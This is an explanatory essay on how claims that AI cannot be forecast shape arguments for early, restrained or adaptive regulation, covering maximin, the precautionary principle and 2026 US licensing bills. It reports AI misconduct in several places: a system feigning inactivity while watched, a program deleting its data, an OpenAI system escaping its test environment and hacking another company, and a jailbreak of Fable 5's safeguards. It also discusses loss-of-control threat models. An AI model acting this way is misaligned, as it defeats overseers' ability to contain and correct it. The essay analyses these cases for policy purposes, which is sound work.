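# How claims that AI cannot be forecast are used to argue for early, restrained and adaptive regulation

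## What it means to say that AI cannot be forecast

AI governance is the body of laws, official guidance and company commitments that steers how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate about it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially transformative AI, which *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defines as AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most participants agree that nobody can say when such systems will arrive, what they will be able to do or what harm they will cause, but they draw opposite policy conclusions from this.

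Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that ignorance is a reason to act early, and that officials should not wait for an exact estimate of the danger when the people who know a technology best warn of catastrophe. He was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify the published odds of human extinction from AI, so a state should not use them to restrict its citizens. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to spend almost without limit on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

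The cases for early, restrained and adaptive regulation all start from the claim that AI cannot be forecast, but that claim alone cannot support all three. Each also depends on a further belief about how bad the harm could be, how well governments regulate or how soon better evidence will come.

### Five unknowns

The statement that AI cannot be forecast combines five claims: that nobody knows when new abilities will arrive, what those abilities will be, what harm they will do, what effect a given rule will have, or when anybody will know more.

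Timing gets the most attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. The researchers in the later survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power centre on the 2030s.

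Developers can forecast a larger model's training loss, a measure of the errors it makes on its training task, fairly well, because the loss falls along a smooth curve as they add data and computing power. But they can't tell from the curve which tasks the model will be able to do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

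The harm the abilities will do is even harder to forecast. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and wants to know how often the drug will cause it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, lack this starting point because they cannot list all the large harms. An analyst can list "AI helps a group make a biological weapon" without knowing which weapon the group would make, how the group would use it or what losses would follow. RAND researchers asked teams to play attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have chosen a deadlier weapon or found another use for the model. The exercise dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is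 also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Even if regulators could forecast a harm from AI, they might not know what a rule against it would achieve. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, with tiers of risk based on a system's intended use. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, then spread rapidly, and because they have no particular intended use, negotiators had to add a clause for them midway. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, observe that if these models had spread after enactment, the Act might have been largely useless against them. They have a similar worry about the Act's threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. Better methods could produce the same abilities with less computation, and developers could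 aim just under the threshold. Older fields of regulation have the same problem. According to *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, economists who reviewed thirteen American environmental rules found that, for nearly 70% of them, firms had complied in ways the agency did not expect.

Nobody knows when the uncertainty will end, and Sarma and colleagues warn that it may last beyond the point when governments have to decide. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. More data of the same kind may therefore not resolve much of the disagreement. Leading benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to track progress, also often saturate within two years, after which they no longer distinguish between strong models.

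A person can be sure about one of these unknowns and ignorant of another. An engineer may trust the loss curve completely and have no idea how the next model will answer a chemistry question. Winter and Bullock express "profound uncertainty" about the abilities and dangers of transformative AI, yet they are certain that it will need some government oversight and that the institutions will take years to build. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, holds that nobody can know the outcomes of generative AI in advance, yet confidently concludes that rules based on risk management cannot prevent the harm. Tokson's argument instead depends on regulation working, since early regulation is the safer choice only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe. People who base a policy on the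 unpredictability of AI have usually treated at least one of the five unknowns as predictable.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for chances that somebody can measure and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can. Knight wanted to explain profit. Firms can plan around a measured risk, so under perfect competition nobody would earn a profit by bearing one, and only uncertainty leaves room for gain or loss.

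Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a catastrophic asteroid strike. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. For human extinction from AI, there is no comparable record of smaller events to extrapolate from.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, adds a case on either side of Knight's. Under bounded uncertainty, an analyst can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. Under ignorance, the analyst cannot even name the kinds of harm. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always imply some odds. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out odds from the choices his two Labradors make about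 traffic and strangers, but that this does not make the dogs well informed. He grants that pure uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation, since officials can often find at least a range.

Deep uncertainty is a broader term from the study of long-range planning. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the standard definition, a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Kolt and colleagues apply the term to AI, where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.38%, and few people changed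 their minds. An official could not have taken either figure as a measurement. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, avoids this difficulty in its work on AI up to 2030 by offering a set of plausible futures without probabilities.

These distinctions matter because regulators have to give reasons for their rules. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs, and to quantify both as far as they usefully can. Under risk, a rule that would remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss is worth $100 million, and an agency can defend it at any cost below that.

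Under bounded uncertainty, the agency can sometimes still decide whether to regulate. Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth adopting because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can count against a rule. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits, banning it would be a mistake. Sunstein then supposes a technology worth $900 million that might cause any of a wide range of grave harms, with unknown probabilities. In that case, the agency cannot decide by comparing costs and benefits.

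Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, allows an agency to postpone a decision until it has better data, but adds that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that an agency short of information will seldom be able to calculate those costs either, so waiting needs as much justification as acting now. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of justification on whoever wants restrictions, because a government owes an explanation to the people who bear the costs of its rules. Tokson replies that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds.

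### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Delay also makes a technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments could steer a technology easily early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because companies have invested in the product, people have arranged their lives around it, and both will fight to keep it.

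Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the motor car. Later experience has been better than his dilemma would suggest. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have controlled many technological dangers well. A new factory process may emit familiar chemicals, so regulators can foresee the harm without understanding the process. By contrast, nobody could fully calculate how complex systems such as civil aviation and nuclear power would fail, but a few competent operators ran them and could build in many layers of protection. Parson expects more trouble where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, and that description fits general-purpose AI well.

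Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma ignore the remedies in the same book. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to keep several options available so that they don't depend on any one. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few huge, specialised plants.

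The pacing problem is related to Collingridge's dilemma and often confused with it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant has written of a growing gap between emerging technologies and the law. Technology moves quickly while legislatures and agencies move slowly, so rules arrive late or fit the previous generation of products. The AI Act, for example, took almost three years to get from proposal to approval, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Passing laws faster would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament would still not know what to put in them, and even a parliament with perfect foresight could still be too slow.

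### Two kinds of rule and four instruments

Anticipatory regulation means rules that a government makes before a harm has appeared, based on what it expects to happen. Such rules can prevent the harm altogether, but the expectation may be wrong. Winter and Bullock cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. Researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, accept that governments must make assumptions about AI, but ask governments to label those assumptions and work out the downsides of a policy if, for instance, progress flattened.

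Adaptive regulation means rules designed to be monitored and changed as knowledge grows. Reuel and Undheim contrast it with the habit of writing a law and leaving it alone for five or ten years. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), also from George Washington University, recommends it as the default for emerging technologies because information starts out poor and the technology keeps changing. A rule can be both anticipatory and adaptive if legislators act early and provide for revision.

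Four legal instruments recur in the debate. Licensing forbids developers to release a model, or even to build it, until a public body approves it. A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test a product under supervision and relaxed rules for a limited time. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A trigger-based rule is enacted now but takes effect only when a specified indicator crosses a set threshold. A contributor to Harvard's JOLT Digest has proposed this kind of rule for AI.

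Whether AI can be forecast has become a pressing question because surprises now come faster than institutions can respond. Sarma and colleagues record that expert forecasts for human-level AI moved from the middle of the century towards the near term in five years. They note that some credible forecasters, including laboratory leaders, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level within one to four years. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some leading laboratories say AI now writes most of the code for its own successors. They also estimate that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers.

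## The case for acting early, and licensing before release

People who want governments to act early on AI argue that nobody can rule out the worst outcomes or undo them if they happen. A government that wrongly restricts a harmless technology can lift the restriction after losing a few years of benefits, but one that wrongly allows a technology that kills millions of people or permanently escapes human control cannot correct its mistake. An official who cannot tell which mistake is ahead therefore has a reason to prefer the one that can be corrected.

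Environmental lawyers call this reasoning the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions also require developers to prove a product is safe before anyone may use it.

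### Who has to prove what

The mild form of the precautionary principle rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay and leaves almost everything else open. The strong form also settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, by assigning the burden of proof. American law assigns that burden differently for different products. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A ladder maker needs no such permission, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission must show that a ladder is unreasonably dangerous before banning it. The two systems would ban much the same products if evidence were plentiful, but when it is scarce they would not, because whoever has to prove something will usually fail. Almost all the evidence about future AI systems is inconclusive, so most decisions about them depend on who bears the burden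 of proof.

Tokson wants early regulation but does not insist on the strong form. He argues that regulators may take precautions whenever an uncertain technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he calls AI a prime example. He rejects both a flexible, wait-and-see policy and a hands-off one. He accepts that a restriction could be wrong on other grounds, for instance if officials judge that the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is no past record on which to base the odds of extinction, and Tokson responds by splitting extinction into three steps that do have precedents.

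First, somebody must build a system more capable than humans in general, and he points to chess, Go and the other fields where machines already win. The system must then turn out to be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. His examples include a program trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data, and another that learned to pretend to be inactive while researchers were watching. Finally, the misaligned system must drive humans extinct. He cites the animals that invasive species have wiped out, and the human effect on other species, which now disappear at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three.

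Multiplying the estimates is sound if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the result cannot be more exact than its parts. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of superhuman AI at 20% to 80%, the chance that it would be misaligned at 5% to 50%, and the chance that a misaligned system would end humanity at 10% to 50%. The product runs from 0.1% to 20%. That range is enough to show that the risk is not zero, which is all Tokson's argument requires, but it is too wide for an official to judge how much benefit to give up to avoid the risk.

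Since 2024, advocates of early action have gained a different kind of evidence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The system combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not released. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and safety organisations in a letter to the Senate. They wrote that the summer's incidents should have made the catastrophic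 risk clear, and that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

These arguments depend less on ignorance than Tokson's did. The Hugging Face breach is direct evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own model. But OpenAI had been measuring the system's skill by prompting it to attempt advanced attacks, so the breach is weak evidence about how often a model would attack without being prompted. It is relevant to Tokson's second step but barely to his third.

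People who accept the premise that AI cannot be forecast have proposed very different laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna plans a ban on self-improving AI that would last until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). No evidence of safety could lift Sanders's ban, whereas Khanna's sets a burden of proof, backed by criminal penalties.

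Others accept the case for acting early but object to a particular law. California's SB 1047, which Tokson praised in 2024 as a small step in the right direction, would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audit, before a model's release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-stakes settings.

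### Maximin

The maximin decision rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends it for uncertain catastrophic risks because it needs no probabilities. The numbers in the table below are invented and stand for gains and losses to society on a single scale.

| Policy | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 20 | −200 | −200 |
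| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcome of allowing is −200 and the worst outcome of restricting is 0, so an official who follows maximin restricts.

An official who had odds of danger could compare averages instead. If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, the average result of allowing it is 20(1 − p) − 200p, or 20 − 220p, which is above zero whenever p is below 1/11, or about 9%. The official would allow the technology at 8% and restrict it at 10%. Nobody can measure the danger of future AI to within two percentage points, so a rule that doesn't need that measurement is attractive.

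Maximin takes no account of how much the official gives up. The rule would still require restriction if the gain from allowing were 20,000 instead of 20, or if the possible loss were −1. For this reason, Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators, but he makes exceptions in *Maximin* (2020). Sometimes the worst case is so bad or so likely that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favour preventing it anyway, and then maximin does no harm. The other main exception is uncertainty in Knight's sense, where the rule may be reasonable if the worst case is catastrophic, though less so if preventing it would impose very high costs or forfeit very large gains. The table fits this exception, since the official gives up 20 to avoid losing 200. But advocates of AI often promise gains nearer to 20,000, and Sunstein warns that a chance of extraordinary benefit can be the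 mirror image of a worst case.

The worst case of restricting an AI system can also be catastrophic. A rival country or company might build the same system with fewer safeguards, or people might keep dying of a disease that the system would have found a cure for.

| Policy | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 20 | −200 | −200 |
| Restrict, but a rival builds it anyway | 0 | −200 | −200 |
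| Restrict, and lose a vital cure | −200 | 0 | −200 |

Every policy now has the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose between them. Sunstein made a similar complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong precautionary principle, read literally, forbids every course, including regulation, because each carries some danger. Other considerations have to break the tie, and here they favour allowing. If a rival cannot be stopped, allowing does at least as well as restricting in both columns. Where restriction would mean losing a cure, an official who could assign odds would restrict only if the chance of danger exceeded 52%, compared with 9% before.

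Advocates of precaution reply that the two worst cases differ in permanence and likelihood. A later government can lift a restriction, and researchers may find the cure some other way, so the loss from restricting might be scored −50, compared with −200 for extinction. The worst outcome of restricting is then better than the worst outcome of allowing, so an official following maximin would again restrict. This reply is strong, although the loss is permanent for patients who die in the meantime.

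Maximin does not take likelihood into account, so an appeal to likelihood abandons it. Saying that a lost cure is less probable than a loss of control is a forecast, if only a rough one, and the case for maximin was that nobody could make one. Officials may know enough to rank the two risks by likelihood, since that takes less knowledge than giving percentages. But once they do, they are weighing risks in the ordinary way, and their opponents may do the same.

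The objection that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway is harder to answer than the objection that restriction could delay a cure, because a disaster would be equally permanent whoever caused it. Restriction in one country helps only if it slows the rival, gives the rest of the world time to prepare or forms part of an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort, which would answer the objection if it worked. The issue is awkward for legislators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, calls for mandatory independent monitors inside AI companies but adds that the country must not cede ground to China.

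### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

Licensing, which writes the strong form of the precautionary principle into law, had prominent supporters in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of ability and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and that models spread quickly once released. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce the standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts that period with a later one, when the federal government opposed state rules on frontier AI for fear that they would discourage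 its development.

After the fight over SB 1047, legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Their bills would require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risk. Governments would learn what developers plan to do, but developers would not have to wait for permission to release a model.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in Congress that would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) aims for regulatory decisions made "on the basis of empirical testing". The Machine Intelligence Research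 Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that Congress would also receive a recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing. The bill is precautionary in form, but its sponsors assume that a year of tests would reduce ignorance about AI. They were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

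By December 2026 three stronger bills were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to the release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It would in effect write into law the Trump administration's unpublished framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive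 and contains no binding federal safety standards.

### A model's path through a licensing system

A licensing law first has to say whose models it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its duties with the developer's size and tied coverage to research spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it would reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bases coverage on computing power. A group of senators has discussed a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities, which at present would mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, citing Reuters). An agency can check spending and computation before a model is finished, but it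 can judge capabilities only after testing, so a law based on capabilities needs some tests to find out which models to test.

The developer then submits its evidence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, this would have included a risk-management framework, a model card (a document describing what a model can do and how the developer tested it), independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said the aim is for companies to be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

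Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test the models, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private bodies called independent verification organisations. Private testers are quicker to find if the government lacks experts, but they need clients. The industry has also objected to private testing. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed similar audits in a bipartisan bill because the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

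The proposals differ most on the standard of proof the regulator should apply to the results. Under the MONITOR Act, a model cannot be released without approval, so doubt counts against the developer. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block one that seems unacceptably dangerous.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress puts the burden on the government. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the coverage. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk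 would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

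A legal test of imminent risk requires the kind of foresight that advocates of early action say nobody has. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives expert help with dangerous pathogens, but they cannot say whether anybody will use it for that. The Commerce Department might well lose in court, because the model's ability to help with an attack does not show that an attack is imminent. The draft therefore suits people who expect tests to reveal danger clearly and shortly before harm occurs.

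There is also a case for involving a judge, because officials can block a model for bad reasons or on thin evidence. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said they came from a framework it had been advocating since June, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported on at the time. After the leak, the company's head of federal affairs said that it would rewrite the wording on state laws. The Senate negotiators have discussed another design, in which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike in Anthropic's draft, the model would stay off the market unless the company won.

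Regulators may need to act even after approving a model, because they may learn something new once it is released. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, starting almost as soon as the act became law. The bipartisan bill that Roll Call describes would require developers to build in a means of shutting their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusal.

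The government has already used export controls to force one withdrawal. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody until the department lifted the controls later that month. This shows that the government can quickly take a model offline if the developer runs it on its own servers. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its files, which is a reason to test such models before release.

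A licence that applies only at release does not cover the developer's own use of the model. The groups behind the ARI letter want models examined before internal and external deployment, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before both. The Hugging Face breach happened inside OpenAI, before any release, so a release licence would not have prevented it. Testing before internal use might not have prevented it either, because the system escaped during a test. To prevent such accidents, regulators need rules on how companies contain a model while they study it. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft but credits it with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

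| Proposal | What stands between a model and the public | Who tests | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government-set standards, and a power to block | Government evaluators inside the company | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A government power to block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
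| Anthropic's draft | A court order, if the government wins one | Evaluators who certify themselves | Overrides state frontier AI laws |

The last column covers preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters more when forecasts are poor, because without it a state can act if Congress has guessed wrong. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that a law that overrides state rules should at least set up a federal system that can change over time. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that the states have a moral duty to protect their residents if Congress passes nothing.

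### What the tests have to reveal

Licensing requires little foresight about what AI models will be able to do or when. An agency with the power to refuse a licence can test each model as it arrives, so it does not have to guess whether one with dangerous skill in chemistry will come in 2027 or 2035. It also does not need to predict which company will build that model, provided the licensing threshold covers the company. This is an advantage over laws that list forbidden uses in advance.

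Licensing assumes that tests before release reveal the harm that would come after it. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. Evaluators have a few weeks and a limited list of questions. After release, millions of people try other prompts, connect the model to new tools and share what they find. Researchers at another company found a way past the safeguards Anthropic had put on Fable 5. Carpenter and colleagues' complaint that analysts cannot list all the large harms also applies to testing, because evaluators will not test for a harm they have not thought of.

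Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside a company could watch a model develop, which would give them more evidence than a single examination at the end. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could require a set level of human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on growth make tests more trustworthy, because experience with one model is a fair guide to the next if the next is only slightly more able. But limits on ability need a reliable scale for measuring it, and benchmarks soon stop being useful. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce but gives officials less information about what the model can do.

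Liability is another backstop. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a similar plan, argues that liability for severe harms would give the plan's other duties consequences, although the plan states it only as a principle. Under a liability rule, the regulator doesn't have to predict the harm, because a court looks at what happened. This works for accidents that leave a solvent company and living claimants. The catastrophes that motivate licensing may leave neither, so liability can support a licence but cannot replace it.

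### Delay and market power

Every licensing system holds back some harmless products, and the people this hurts rarely know it. An official who approves a dangerous drug will face angry hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know it exists. Officials licensing AI would face the same pressure to be slow. AI companies replace their models quickly, so a six-month review could use up much of a model's useful life. Congress could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but then the burden of proof would shift to the government whenever its testers fell behind.

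Whether government testers fall behind depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a release requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the agency would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. With so few laboratories, delay looks manageable if Congress pays for the testers before it imposes the requirement.

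Delay in the law itself may matter more. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, might come in 2027. If he is right, the limits on growth would take effect after the growth they are meant to control, and only the emergency power would be available in the meantime. Supporters of early action can fairly take this as a reason to legislate sooner, since the regulator will need time to write standards and hire evaluators whenever Congress starts. But it also weakens the claim that licensing is the safe choice when the future of AI is unknown, because licensing protects nobody while the licensing system is being set up.

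The objection about market power is that only rich companies can afford lengthy reviews, so a licence protects them from competitors. Altman's testimony raised this suspicion because OpenAI was asking for a requirement it could already meet. Schiff also warns that regulation "should not be used to lock in monopolies".

Sponsors answer by exempting smaller firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors of the July bill said that tying coverage to large research budgets would let smaller innovators build products without needless red tape. The exemption protects start-ups until they are large enough to challenge the leaders, when the licence makes competing more expensive. This effect on competition is probably modest while the cost of computing power keeps most challengers out anyway. It would grow if training became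 cheap, but then the exemption would also cover firms able to build dangerous models. An exemption for small developers therefore also relies on a forecast that dangerous abilities will remain expensive to create.

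## The case for holding back, and regulatory sandboxes

Opponents of licensing also hold that AI cannot be forecast, but they conclude that a rule against an unforeseen harm is a guess. They argue that such a rule restricts people who have hurt nobody, may write an early mistake into law, and stops the public from learning what a technology does by using it. Most would let companies release their products, and would deal with harms as they appear and put public effort into defences.

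### Why extinction odds persuade nobody who doubts them

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most detailed version of this case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to officials restricting AI because somebody has put the chance of extinction at 10%, but not to academic forecasting or companies' private use of forecasts. Even a 1% chance of a disaster that kills billions implies so much expected harm that, on paper, it supports stopping AI development. Much therefore depends on whether a forecaster can convince a sceptic that the number is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor examine the ways a forecaster might do so.

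The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar, but an insurer can tolerate that. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, extends the method to politics. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it. Tokson's three-step estimate draws on some of the same precedents, so it has the same weakness.

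A forecaster with a reliable theory can do without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers come close to having such a theory. They use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust an impact would throw up and when the darkness would ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how many computations a brain performs and assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as many. Both steps are shaky, and even a correct answer would give no information about loss of control.

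That leaves forecasters with personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among the superforecasters, people with a strong record on questions about world events, the 75th percentile was 1% and the 25th was too close to zero to see on the chart. The written reasons were speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody.

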